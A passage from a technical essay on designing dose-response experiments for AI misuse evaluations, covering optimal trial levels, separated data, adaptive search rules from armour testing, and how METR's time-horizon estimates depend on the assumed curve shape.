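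The bottom of the curve is even harder to measure when some people succeed without AI. Suppose 15% do, and consider the level at which success has risen a tenth of the way from 15% to 100%. A trial at this level gives only 0.033 units of information about the curve's position, compared with 0.09 if nobody succeeded unaided, because most of the successes come from people who didn't need the help. At the most informative level, near the middle of the curve, unaided success reduces the information by only about a quarter.

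The evaluator must also estimate the floor, which takes a large control group. Dette and colleagues worked out one case for deaths before birth in laboratory animals, where about 12% die without exposure and the target is an excess risk of 5%. The c-optimal design puts 40% of the animals in the control group, 55% at a dose slightly above the target and 6% at the highest dose. An even spread over five doses, including the control, is only 56% as efficient, so it would need nearly twice as many animals for the same precision. Their curve has a different formula from the logistic one, but the reason for the large control group is the same whenever the threshold is a gain over unaided performance.

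### The best levels depend on the answer

All of these calculations used the true curve. A real evaluator has to compute the design from nominal values, which are guesses or earlier estimates of the ED50 and slope. Khuri and colleagues call this the design dependence problem, and judged in 2006 that the available remedies solved it only in special cases.

Suppose the evaluator in the example believes that the ED50 is 8 when it is really 5. The D-optimal pair then moves to levels 6.46 and 9.54, where the true chances of success are 81% and 99%. The standard error of the ED50 rises from 0.42 to about 1.33, and bringing it back down to 0.42 would take roughly ten times as many trials. The even spread doesn't rely on a guess, so its standard error stays at 0.53.

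The planners of Active Site's trial made a mistake nearly as large as three levels. For participants with models, the success rate they planned for differed from the observed rate by 2.5 in log-odds, or two and a half levels on a scale where the slope is 1.

Wrong guesses about the slope can be as harmful. Atkinson and Woods computed the D-optimal pair for slopes of 0.5, 1 and 2, then checked how well each pair works when another slope is true.

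| Slope assumed | Efficiency if the slope is 0.5 | If it is 1 | If it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 58% | 6% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 58% |
| 2 | 42% | 75% | 100% |

At an efficiency of 6%, the evaluator needs about 17 times as many trials. This happens when the assumed slope is too shallow, because the two levels are then so far apart that almost every trial at the lower one fails and almost every trial at the upper one succeeds. Assuming too steep a slope is less harmful because it only puts the levels too close together. However, the table applies only if the evaluator has the ED50 right, and a narrow pair of levels around the wrong ED50 can miss the rise altogether.

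The same dependence appears when developers choose benchmark questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) examined HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and found that the most informative questions change drastically as a model's ability grows during training. In *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), a large share of questions carried almost no information for the weakest and strongest models. Allowing for uncertainty about the questions' properties also changed how the questions ranked. The new ranking correlated weakly with the original for models of below-average ability (0.28) and negatively for stronger ones (−0.40).

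Benchmark developers can estimate each question's difficulty from the results of many earlier models. One method in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) adds up each question's information over a group of models already tested and keeps the questions with the highest totals. Misuse evaluators mostly lack this option, because an evaluator planning a laboratory trial with novices has no comparable archive of results at intermediate levels of help.

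Without knowing the curve, a designer can choose levels that work tolerably for a range of plausible curves, or start with a guess and correct it. Dette, Bornkamp and Bretz (2010), in *On the efficiency of adaptive designs*, show that in large samples a two-stage design gives roughly the average of the information from placing trials by the guess and from placing them by the true curve, weighted by the share of trials in each stage. The advantage of two stages is less certain in small samples, because a short first stage can produce a poor estimate of the curve, which then determines where the remaining trials go.

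### What goes wrong with very few trials

The standard errors above come from large-sample approximations, which treat the estimates as normally distributed around the true values. With few trials, the data may be what statisticians call separated, in which case they yield no finite estimate of the slope. For instance, if every trial at the lower of two levels fails while some at the upper level succeed, the best-fitting curve is a vertical jump.

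The chance of separation is about 4% with 20 trials at each level of the D-optimal pair, and about 27% with 10 at each. Vågerö and Sundberg (2004), in *Logistic regression in three-point designs*, calculated the exact chance of an infinite slope for trials at three levels, with success probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. It was 12.2% with 10 trials per level and 1.5% with 20. They also warn that some statistical software returns finite estimates for separated data, so an evaluator should look at the raw counts before trusting a fitted curve.

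The approximations can be badly wrong on average even if most experiments turn out well. *Finite Sample Properties of A-Optimal Designs for Binary Response Data* (Nandy, Jasti and Nandy, 2020) studied designs that minimise the sum of the variances of the curve's two parameters. For 40 trials, the large-sample formula gave a sum of 0.27, but simulations gave 4.84. The two figures agreed only at about 300 trials. Much of the gap probably comes from a minority of experiments with separated or nearly separated data, which give enormous estimates. Vågerö and Sundberg found that when the slope estimate was finite, nominal 95% intervals for the ED50 contained the true value about 94% of the time, even with 10 trials per level.

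In simulations of 40 trials by Nandy and colleagues, the best symmetric pair of levels had success probabilities of about 33% and 67%, much closer to the middle than the formula recommends. Moving the levels inward makes separation very unlikely, but it is a poor choice for someone interested in low probabilities, because levels so close together provide little information about the slope. In the 40-trial example, it would raise the approximate standard error of the ED10 from 0.72 to 1.11.

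Separation is also much more likely when the nominal values are wrong. If the evaluator centres the pair at 8 instead of 5, there is about an 81% chance that all 20 trials at the upper level succeed. The fitted curve then usually jumps at level 6.46, almost one and a half levels above the true ED50, and the large-sample standard error of 1.33 is of little use. Vågerö and Sundberg recommend continuing the experiment with more participants and more levels. Here, the 81% success rate at the lower level would suggest testing lower levels.

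## The first stage: finding the region that matters

An evaluator who doesn't trust the first guess about the curve needs a first stage that only has to find where results change from mostly failures to mostly successes, and collect enough mixed results there to fit a curve. Munitions testers have spent decades refining search rules for this.

### Why six tidy results give no slope

Suppose an evaluator runs one trial at each of levels 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, and the first three fail while the last three succeed. A logistic curve with an ED50 of 5 and a slope of 1 gives these six results a probability of 38%. The probability rises to 74% with a slope of 2 and 99% with a slope of 5. A steeper curve always fits better, so no finite slope is best. The ED50 is uncertain too, since a vertical jump anywhere between 4 and 6 fits perfectly.

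Swapping the results at levels 4 and 6 gives a best-fitting curve with an ED50 of 5 and a slope of 0.73. These messier data yield an estimate because the success at 4 and the failure at 6 limit how steep the curve can be.

Data overlap when the highest level with a failure lies above the lowest level with a success. Otherwise they are separated, as in the first set of six results. Mixed results at a single level don't count as overlap if every trial below it fails and every trial above it succeeds. Wu (1983) points out in *Efficient Model-Based Sequential Designs for Sensitivity Experiments* that further trials can't undo an overlap, so the search can end once the data overlap.

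An evaluator can also get a finite slope from separated data by adding an assumption. A penalised fit scores steeper curves lower, and a Bayesian fit starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the slope chosen before the trials. For the six separated results, a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 gives a most probable slope of 1.1 and an ED20 of 3.7. Doubling the standard deviation raises these to 1.8 and 4.2. The difference comes entirely from the prior, so these fits are better for choosing the next level than for reporting a threshold.

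McKibben, Stabile and colleagues use a Bayesian fit in this way in *Rigorous Bayesian Improvements to Ballistics Armour Testing Methods*, but it performs poorly when the prior is badly wrong. In their simulations of ten shots, the Bayesian design reached overlap 83% of the time when the prior was right. It did so only 16% of the time when the prior put the 50% point far too low and made the spread of the curve five times too wide. They also suggest using a manufacturer's own test data to choose the levels but excluding those data from the official analysis. An outside evaluator could treat an AI company's internal results the same way.

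### Rules that react to the latest result

The up-and-down rule, which Dixon and Mood published in 1948, needs only a starting level and a fixed step. The tester lowers the level by one step after a success and raises it by one step after a failure. The trials then cluster around the ED50. If the step is too large, they may alternate between a level that always fails and one that always succeeds. *Binary Response and Single Stress Factor Test Methods* (Burke and Truett, 2017) gives an armour example with steps of 50 feet per second. The rule produced a reasonable estimate of the 50% point, but the data were separated, so they couldn't be used to estimate the rest of the curve.

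A variant called k-in-a-row targets a lower success probability. The tester raises the level only after k failures in a row and lowers it after any success. The levels settle near the point where k failures in a row have a 50% chance, so the success probability there is 1 − 0.5^(1/k). This is 29% for k = 2 and 21% for k = 3, so using k = 3 is a simple way to search for the ED20.

The Robbins-Monro rule, from 1951, can aim at any probability q:

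x(n+1) = x(n) − (c / n) × (y(n) − q)

Here x(n) is the level of trial n, y(n) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and c sets the size of the steps. With q = 20% and c = 6, a success on the third trial lowers the level by 1.6 and a failure raises it by 0.4. The upward and downward moves balance when a fifth of trials succeed, and dividing by n makes them shrink over time.

In very large samples, the best c for a logistic curve is 1 / (βq(1 − q)). This value works poorly in short experiments because the steps shrink before the level reaches its target. For the ED50 of a curve with a slope of 1, the formula gives c = 4. In one of Wu's simulations, the typical error after 35 trials was 1.19 levels with c = 4 and 0.73 with c = 16.

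### Rules that use all the results

Wu's own method, published in 1985, makes better use of the data by fitting a logistic curve to all the results so far after every trial. The tester runs the next trial at the curve's estimate of the target level, with a limit on how far the level can jump. In the same simulation, the typical error after 35 trials fell to about 0.36. Across all the simulations, the method needed 25% to 60% fewer trials than its best competitor. Wu recommends it for targets between 20% and 80%, where the common S-shaped formulas agree closely, and for expensive trials with quick results.

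However, each simulation began with ten or more trials at preset levels, and Wu discarded the 16 to 114 simulations in every 500 where a curve couldn't be fitted to those trials. The method therefore still needs a separate search at the start.

Neyer's method, from 1994, includes one. The tester supplies the lowest and highest plausible ED50 and a guess, σ, at the spread of the curve. (σ is the standard deviation of a normal curve, roughly 1.7 divided by the logistic slope.) The method then has four steps:

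1. Run the first trial in the middle of the range. After a failure move up, and after a success move down, in growing steps, until both outcomes have occurred.
2. Test halfway between the highest failure and the lowest success, and repeat until the gap is no wider than σ.
3. Test at the D-optimal level, calculated from the middle of the gap and σ. If the data still don't overlap, reduce σ by a fifth and return to step 2.
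4. Once the data overlap, fit the curve after each trial and continue at D-optimal levels.

Wu and Tian's three-phase design (2014) divides the work into search, estimate and approximate. Wu, in *A new procedure for sensitivity testing with two stress factors*, sets out the search phase:

1. Run two trials, a quarter and three quarters of the way along the range. If both fail, test above the range in steps of 1.5σ until one succeeds, and if both succeed, do the reverse. If only the lower one succeeds, the range is too narrow, so test 3σ beyond each end.
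2. While the gap between the highest failure and the lowest success is at least 1.5σ, test at the best-fitting ED50, assuming σ is right. Once the gap is narrower, test 0.3σ above the lowest success. If that trial succeeds, test 0.3σ below the highest failure. If the data still don't overlap, reduce σ by a third and repeat.
3. After overlap, add one or two trials around the middle of the overlapping region.

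The estimate phase then uses D-optimal levels. The optional approximate phase starts at the estimated target level and moves in small steps using a refined Robbins-Monro rule.

The trials just outside the gap in step 2 are essential because a trial inside the gap can never create an overlap. It becomes either the new highest failure or the new lowest success, so it only narrows the gap, a problem Wu calls being trapped in separation.

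### Nine trials by hand

Suppose the true curve has an ED50 of 6 and a slope of 1. The evaluator doesn't know this and starts the three-phase search with a range of 0 to 10 and σ = 1.5. The results below are invented but plausible for this curve.

| Trial | Level | Result | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | Failure | A quarter of the way along the range |
| 2 | 7.5 | Success | Three quarters of the way along |
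| 3 | 5.0 | Failure | Best-fitting ED50; the gap is 5 |
| 4 | 6.3 | Success | Best-fitting ED50; the gap is 2.5 |
| 5 | 6.75 | Success | The gap is now 1.3, so test 0.3σ above it |
| 6 | 4.55 | Failure | Test 0.3σ below the gap |
| 7 | 6.6 | Failure | No overlap, so σ falls to 1; test above the gap again |
| 8 | 5.95 | Success | Overlap reached; test below its middle |
| 9 | 6.95 | Success | Test above its middle |

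Trial 7 makes it possible to fit a curve, because the failure at 6.6 lies above the success at 6.3. After trial 9, the search has found the right region, and the best-fitting logistic curve has an ED50 of 5.9, with a standard error of about 0.5.

It has hardly measured the slope, though. The estimate is 2.2, with a standard error of about 1.5, and the true value is 1. Because the fitted curve is too steep, it puts the ED20 at about 5.3, where the true chance of success is 32%. The D-optimal choice for trial 10 is about 5.2, close to the estimated ED20. A trial there would help show how quickly success falls below the ED50.

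### Seven methods compared on armour

The most useful comparison is *Ballistic Resistance Testing Techniques*, from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation. Johnson, Freeman and colleagues simulated seven methods for finding the velocity at which a projectile perforates armour. Their simulated tests used 20 or 40 shots, though real tests rarely use as many as 20. The guessed 50% point, the velocity at which half of shots perforate, was either right or off by two standard deviations of the true curve, and the guessed spread was a third, a half, two or three times the true one. The study covered 336 combinations of method and conditions, with 1,000 simulated tests of each.

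The comparison also included Langlie's method, which repeatedly averages the latest level with an earlier one, and two variants of Robbins-Monro. The table ranks the methods from smallest to largest bias.

| Method | 50% point | 10% point |
|---|---|---|
| Up-and-down | Fourth | Last |
| Langlie | Top three | Fifth |
| K-in-a-row | Fifth | Fourth |
| Delayed Robbins-Monro | Bottom two | Second |
| Robbins-Monro-Joseph | Bottom two | First |
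| Neyer | Top three | Sixth |
| Three-phase | Top three | Third |

Poor starting guesses hurt the up-and-down and k-in-a-row methods most. When the assumed spread was twice the true one, k-in-a-row took steps too large to settle at the 10% point, which was the largest single source of error there. Delayed Robbins-Monro became erratic in tests longer than 20 shots because its velocity steps became too small for testers to set accurately. Neyer's method and the three-phase design performed best when the guesses were wrong. Johnson, Freeman and Chen (2016) recommend one of these two in *Tutorial on Sensitivity Testing in Live Fire Test and Evaluation*.

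The two designs still differ when the guess is extremely bad. If the guessed ED50 is 8 true standard deviations too low and the guessed spread is an eighth of the true one, the original three-phase design would probably need more than 30 trials to get its first success, because it moves up in equal steps of about 0.19 standard deviations. Neyer's design keeps doubling its steps and would reach the true ED50 on the seventh trial. Neyer's simulations confirmed this weakness in the three-phase design, and a later version of it expands its search faster. An evaluator can hardly be that far off on a scale that runs only from no AI to full access.

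A newer study by Jenkin, Cazzolato and colleagues, *E50 testing for stab-resistant body armour evaluation*, compared nine designs, including the revised three-phase design, using 81 starting guesses and 12, 24, 36 or 48 trials. With good guesses and 12 trials, the up-and-down and Langlie methods had typical errors of 4.4% at the 50% point and 18% at the 5% point. Neyer's method and the three-phase design, using D-optimal levels, had errors of about 4.8% and 16%, and were much less sensitive to the starting guess. The best designs at 48 trials used the first 24 for search and D-optimal levels, then moved to the 5% point, where their typical error was 7.9%. A design that moved to the 5% point before the data overlapped often failed to produce usable data in small samples.

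In McKibben and colleagues' ten-shot simulations, up-and-down, the oldest rule, reached overlap more often than any other method. It did so 92% of the time with a perfect guess and 34% with the bad one, compared with 83–85% and 15–26% for the others. McKibben and colleagues don't know whether this would hold with other settings. Even if it does, reaching overlap quickly is not enough, and up-and-down was the worst of the seven armour methods at the 10% point, which is closer to what a safety evaluator needs.

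All of these rules assume that success never falls as the level rises, and can settle in the wrong place if it does.

### One trial at a time, or in batches

Trial-by-trial rules suit armour testing because each shot gives its result at once. They suit short agent runs for the same reason. If a run takes a day but several can go in parallel, testing small batches at different levels saves time and loses little precision.

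Trial-by-trial rules are usually impractical with people. A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes about eight weeks, so running just ten participants one after another would take about a year and a half. Shot-by-shot designs are often impractical even for small arms, according to Hohnecker's *Optimal Two-Stage Bayesian Design for Penetration Limit Velocity Testing*, which proposes a design in which testers set the velocities only twice.

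Batches also let the evaluator randomise. If each participant's level depends on the previous result, staff can often predict the next level, and this may influence whom they enrol, even unintentionally. Participants at different levels also arrive at different times, perhaps with different experience of AI. In a batch, the evaluator can fix the levels and the size of the control group in advance, then assign participants at random.

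However, a batch needs more trials than the three-phase search to reach overlap. In simulations by Burke and Truett, the search took a median of 8 to 12 trials, depending on the conditions, and at most 14 in three quarters of cases. With the true curve from the worked example, a single batch of ten trials, one at each level from 1 to 10, produces overlapping data only 49% of the time. A batch of twenty, two at each level, does so 81% of the time. Concentrating those twenty trials at levels 2, 4, 6 and 8 lowers the chance to 73%, so a first batch should use many levels with few trials at each.

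Splitting the search into two batches works better still. The evaluator runs the batch of ten first and adds two trials at each level from 4 to 8 only if the results are separated. This gives about a 91% chance of overlap and uses 15 trials on average. In *Sequential two-stage d-optimality sensitivity test for binary response data*, Wang, Pu and colleagues similarly use two stages of evenly spread levels to reach overlap, followed by D-optimal levels.

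Full access is the top of the scale, so if people fail even there, the search can't move any higher. Armour testers seldom have this problem. The first batch should therefore include several trials at full access. If ten out of ten fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is still 26%, but the ED50 almost certainly lies beyond the scale. The evaluator can then choose an easier task or record partial progress before spending the rest of the budget.

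### How much of the budget to spend

For an evaluator with 40 trials, the main choice is between spending about a quarter of them on the search and spending about half.

A short first stage leaves more trials for the levels that matter. In the earlier forty-trial example, an even spread was about 69% as efficient as the D-optimal pair. If the later trials were placed perfectly, a first stage of ten evenly spread trials would keep overall efficiency at 92% or more, twenty at 84% or more, and thirty at 77% or more. A first stage of thirty would also leave only ten trials to place using its results.

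Doubling the first stage from ten to twenty lowers efficiency by at most about eight percentage points, and in the single-batch example it cuts the chance of separation from 51% to 19%. That is worthwhile in human trials, where a failed search may mean recruiting another cohort. A sensible plan is to reserve 20 of 40 participants for the search, recruit them as two batches of ten, and move on early if the first batch overlaps. The evaluator should reserve more participants for the search when the guess about the curve comes from a different task or an older model.

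When agent runs finish quickly, the evaluator can stop the search as soon as the data overlap, so fewer runs need to be reserved for it. Ten to fourteen of 40 should usually be enough. Burke and Truett's 28-shot example has a similar split, with 8 shots for the search, 10 at D-optimal levels and 10 near the 10% point. If the data haven't overlapped by a preset limit, it is better to report the gap between the highest failure and the lowest success than to use all the runs on the search.

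An evaluator who wants only a low quantile, such as the ED10, may estimate it more accurately by targeting it as soon as the data overlap. In Neyer's simulations of 40 trials with a correctly guessed spread, switching at that point gave a typical error of about 0.33 standard deviations at the 10% point. Switching after 25 trials gave 0.37, and using D-optimal levels throughout gave 0.43. The simulations fitted the curve with the same formula that generated the data, so they show this gain only for an evaluator who has the right formula.

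## Later stages: guarding against a wrong curve

Once the search has produced overlapping data, the evaluator can fit a curve and use it to choose levels for the remaining trials. That curve can be wrong in two ways. It may have the right shape but the wrong ED50 or slope, an error that later trials tend to correct. Or the true curve may have a different shape, so that no choice of ED50 and slope fits it at every level. More trials at the same few levels won't correct that error and may not reveal it.

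*A reinforced learning approach to optimal design under model uncertainty* (Ai, Dette and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on drug trials, which found that designs computed from a single guess at the curve performed moderately well when the parameters were wrong but were highly sensitive to a wrong shape.

A small calculation shows why the curve's shape matters so much at low success rates. It compares three S-shaped curves that agree exactly at 20% and 50% success: the logistic curve with an ED50 of 6 and a slope of 1, a curve based on the normal distribution, and one based on the Cauchy distribution, which approaches 0% and 100% very slowly.

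| Curve | ED50 | ED20 | ED10 | ED5 | Success without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.2% |
| Normal | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 0.01% |
| Cauchy | 6.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 | None | 5.3% |

An evaluator who runs every trial at levels 4.6 and 6 can't tell these curves apart. If the Cauchy curve is true, a rule that allows help up to the logistic ED5 permits a success rate of about 10%, twice what the evaluator intended. Adding a control group of twenty people without AI wouldn't reliably reveal the difference, because under the Cauchy curve there is still about a one-in-three chance that all twenty would fail.

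### What the assumed shape did to METR's estimates

METR's time horizons show how large this effect can be with real data. The dose is the difficulty of a task, which METR measures by the time a skilled human needs. In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depended on the choice of curve. Its suite then had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model usually attempted each task eight times. For each model, METR fits

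p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, β is the slope, and h is the 50% time horizon, which is the ED50 on this scale. Tasks from large families get less weight, so that many near-copies of one task don't dominate the fit. The horizon for any other success probability q is

horizon(q) = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β), which depends heavily on the slope β. If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours with a slope of 1, but only 1.2 hours with a slope of 0.6.

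The fitted slope in turn depends heavily on a few odd results. On very short tasks the logistic curve predicts almost certain success, yet models occasionally fail them. Near the horizon, where the odds are about even, a failure lowers the log-likelihood by 0.7. A failure to which the curve gave a 0.1% chance lowers it by 6.9, as much as ten failures near the horizon. One such failure on a trivial task therefore flattens the best-fitting curve, which then also declines more slowly on long tasks. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there was little evidence to lower the curve's predictions for long tasks.

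METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time, by changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, but the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to just over 0.9.

METR then tried eleven alternatives to its usual fit.

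| Change | Versions tried |
|---|---|
| Restrict the slope | One common slope for all models |
| Leave room for failure on easy tasks | A ceiling of 99.5% on success; the same ceiling, with attempts at one task tending to succeed or fail together |
| Use another S-shaped formula | Cauchy; Weibull, borrowed from survival analysis |
| Give extreme probabilities less influence | Least squares with the logistic curve; least squares with the Cauchy curve |
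| Drop the fixed formula | Local regression; a monotone spline; a monotone piecewise fit; a rolling average |

For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive because it was closest to the end of the suite's task range. Estimates for most older models changed less, since their success rates fell from high to low well inside that range.

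METR tested which curve predicted best by leaving out one task family at a time, refitting each model's curve and comparing the prediction with the results it had left out. The common slope did best on both of METR's measures of error. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than accuracy, even with well over a thousand attempts for a typical model. An evaluator with only forty trials, split between, say, novices and experts, would probably do better to start by fitting one slope to both groups and a separate ED50 to each.

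Penalised fits help with separated data, but METR's experience shows that the choice of penalty matters. Its earlier software pulled every slope towards zero, which METR came to regard as a mistake. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Pulling the slopes towards their average instead improved the predictions, and stronger pulls improved them further, up to the point where all the slopes were equal. A penalty can therefore be useful, but it should favour a slope that the evaluator finds plausible, and a slope of zero is seldom plausible.

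In an earlier post, METR described another weakness of two-parameter curves. The same slope has to fit both ends, so a model that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR recommends a monotone spline (a flexible curve made of joined pieces that never reverses direction) to anyone with enough tasks to fit one. Few misuse evaluations will have enough trials, but they can add the floor c from the earlier formula, which does for low levels of help what METR's 99.5% ceiling does for easy tasks. With the floor, a few unaided successes no longer flatten the whole curve.

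### Errors larger than the shape

METR thinks the selection of tasks adds more uncertainty to its estimates than the choice of curve does. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so both the 12-hour and the 9-hour estimate lie well inside it. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few long ones.

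The doses were also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third of a task's true time and three times as long. Where nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, METR relied on researchers' guesses, 80% of which fall within a factor of four of the true time. A rough correction for this noise lowered the 12-hour estimate to about 7 hours 40 minutes. It lowered the common-slope estimate by only 6%, to 7 hours 50 minutes, so the simpler curve was much less sensitive to errors in the dose. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

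*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the usual spread between people shifts the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A misuse evaluator can likewise expect a comparison of two models on the same tasks to be more trustworthy than an estimate of the exact level at which either one becomes dangerous.

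The logarithmic scale for difficulty may be wrong too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 models on 228 tasks, using a spline to convert the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI. The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 3-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for these models, but 5-hour tasks are much harder. The refitted horizons predicted held-out results better than METR's did. An evaluator who doubled the human time from each level to the next would waste several levels on that flat stretch.

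METR has updated its estimates since March. METR (2026) reported that in January it had raised the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the best models soon became too capable for the larger set as well. From May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, doubling every 3.6 months. The percentages from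 March therefore describe an older suite, but the reason for them will return whenever a model gets close to the hardest tasks available.

### Planning for several sets of parameters

Most of METR's remedies change the analysis, but a designer can also choose the levels so that a wrong guess does less damage. The simplest way is to consider several sets of nominal values instead of one and look for a design that works reasonably well for all of them.

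For each set of values θ, the designer first works out how good a design could possibly be if θ were true. With two unknown parameters, the efficiency of a design is

efficiency(design, θ) = √(det M(design, θ) / det M(best design for θ, θ))

Here M is the information matrix and det its determinant. The designer can then combine the efficiencies in two ways.

An *averaged* design maximises π₁ × efficiency(design, θ₁) + π₂ × efficiency(design, θ₂) + …, where each π is the probability of the corresponding set θ. A *maximin* design maximises the lowest efficiency without using the probabilities.

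Suppose that after the first stage, the evaluator estimates a slope of about 1 but is unsure whether the ED50 is 3, 5 or 7. The table gives the efficiency of five designs, each with the same number of trials at every level it uses.

| Levels | If ED50 is 5 | If ED50 is 3 or 7 | Average, all three equally likely | Average, 60% on ED50 = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.46 and 6.54 | 100% | 56% | 70% | 82% |
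| 3, 5, 7 | 93% | 64% | 73% | 81% |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 85% | 71% | 76% | 79% |
| 2, 5, 8 | 78% | 73% | 75% | 76% |
| 0, 1, 2, …, 10 | 69% | 65% | 66% | 68% |

Which of these designs is best depends on the criterion. If the three ED50 values are equally likely, the design with levels 2, 4, 6 and 8 has the highest average efficiency. An evaluator who puts 60% on the middle value would choose the D-optimal pair for that value, even though it performs poorly at the other two. The maximin choice is levels 2, 5 and 8. It needs about 28% more trials than the pair if the ED50 is 5, but about a quarter fewer if it is 3 or 7. Even the plain spread over eleven levels has a better worst case than the pair.

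Averaging protects against the errors the evaluator considers likely, so it is only as good as the probabilities the evaluator assigns. Maximin needs no probabilities, but a single far-fetched value can determine the whole design, so the evaluator has to decide carefully which values to include. In later stages, both calculations should count the trials already run. The information from old and new trials adds up, so the evaluator computes M for all the trials together and chooses only the new levels. If the first stage already covered the ends of the scale, the new trials can test other levels.

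Dette and colleagues calculated how much the guarantee weakens as uncertainty grows, using their example of deaths before birth in laboratory animals. Across a narrow range of parameters, the maximin design was always at least 97.6% as efficient as the best possible design. Across the widest range, the guarantee fell to 75.7%. An even spread over five doses guaranteed 54.9% for the narrow range and 50.2% for the widest. The maximin designs hardly differed from the ordinary c-optimal design, with the same control group, middle dose and top dose, but they put up to 12% of the animals at the top dose instead of 6%. When Dette and colleagues also allowed for uncertainty about how strongly animals in one litter resemble each other, the guarantee over a similarly wide range dropped to about 65%, and the designs needed a fourth dose.

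The guarantee holds only for the quantity and range the designer planned for. Dette and colleagues used a maximin design for deaths to estimate a threshold for a broader outcome, death or malformation. In 13 of 16 cases it was still more efficient than the even spread, often by a wide margin. In the worst case its efficiency was 44%, against 77% for the even spread and 27% for the design based on a single guess. A similar loss of efficiency could occur if an evaluator planned the levels around one step of a task and later used the data to find a threshold for the whole task.

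### Planning for several curves

Averaging over parameters doesn't help much if every set belongs to the same wrong formula. For their asthma trial, Bornkamp and colleagues therefore averaged over the five curves that the clinical team considered plausible. Their criterion is

Ψ = V₁^α₁ × V₂^α₂ × … × V₅^α₅

V₁ is the variance of the estimated threshold if the first curve is true, α₁ is the probability of that curve, and so on. The best design minimizes Ψ. This amounts to averaging the logarithms of the variances, so halving the variance under one curve counts as much as halving it under any other equally probable curve. An average of the variances themselves would mostly reflect whichever curve makes the threshold hardest to estimate.

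After each stage, the method goes through four steps:

1. Update the probability of each curve. The new probability is proportional to the old one times the likelihood of the data under that curve, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand.
2. Re-estimate each curve's parameters, using the same prior assumptions to keep early estimates from going to extremes.
3. Drop any curve on which no dose reaches the required gain. If that removes every curve, divide the next batch equally among the doses.
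4. Otherwise, choose the next batch so that Ψ is as small as possible for all the trials together.

The third step is a useful safeguard in a misuse evaluation because an early fit may well suggest that no available level of help reaches the threshold. Its last resort is an even spread across the available levels, which doesn't rely on the fit.

Bornkamp and colleagues simulated trials with 300 patients and zero to nine interim analyses, running each scenario 5,000 times. Adapting the doses reduced the average error of the estimated minimum effective dose under all five curves, and also under a straight line, which was not among the candidates. Most of the improvement came from the first one, two or four interim analyses. For one curve, they calculated that an equal split without adaptation needed about 500 patients to match the precision of 300 with nine interim analyses.

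The gain was smallest for a curve whose threshold lay at 42, because the trial had no dose between 20 and 50 and no allocation rule can make up for a missing level. This is a reason to prepare more levels of help in a misuse evaluation than the first stage will use. The clinical team took much the same approach, planning to start with four active doses and a placebo, run one interim analysis after 150 patients, and then allow all seven active doses.

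These results probably overstate what the method can do with forty success-or-failure trials. The asthma trial had 300 patients, and each supplied a measurement of lung function, which carries more information than a yes or no. Suppose an evaluator gives the logistic and Cauchy curves from the start of the section a 50% probability each, the logistic one is true, and the first stage has two trials at every level from 1 to 10. On average, the results would multiply the odds in favour of the logistic curve by only about 1.4, raising its probability to 58%. A real evaluator would learn even less, because this calculation assumes that both curves' parameters are known exactly. With so few trials, the choice of candidate curves and their initial probabilities is mostly a matter of judgement. The main use of the candidate curves is to keep some trials at levels where they differ.

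Ai and colleagues have a simpler way to keep checking the shape. At each stage, their method picks one candidate curve at random, favouring those that have fitted well so far. It then splits the batch between the best design for that curve and an even spread. The even spread takes half of the batch the first time the method picks a curve, a third the next time and a quarter after that. The method uses each stage's own data to decide which curve to credit, so an early mistake doesn't carry over into later evaluations.

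In simulations with three possible curves and 150 measurements taken in ten stages, this adaptive method always estimated the parameters more efficiently than the alternatives, which included an even spread and an averaged design. The designs differed little in how well they identified the right curve. In the one difficult case, with noisy data and two similar curves, the even spread did as well as the adaptive method, and both were more accurate than the other designs. The responses were again continuous measurements. The method also doesn't re-estimate each curve's parameters between stages, so it guards against a wrong shape much more than against wrong parameters.

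### Wrong labels and small errors everywhere

A list of candidate curves can omit the true one, and every method so far has assumed that evaluators record outcomes correctly. *Robust designs for dose–response studies* (Wiens, 2021) allows the true curve to differ from the fitted one by an unknown amount at each level, and allows for some successes being recorded as failures and vice versa.

Even rare labelling errors matter at the bottom of the curve. If a share γ of outcomes has the wrong label, the recorded success rate is

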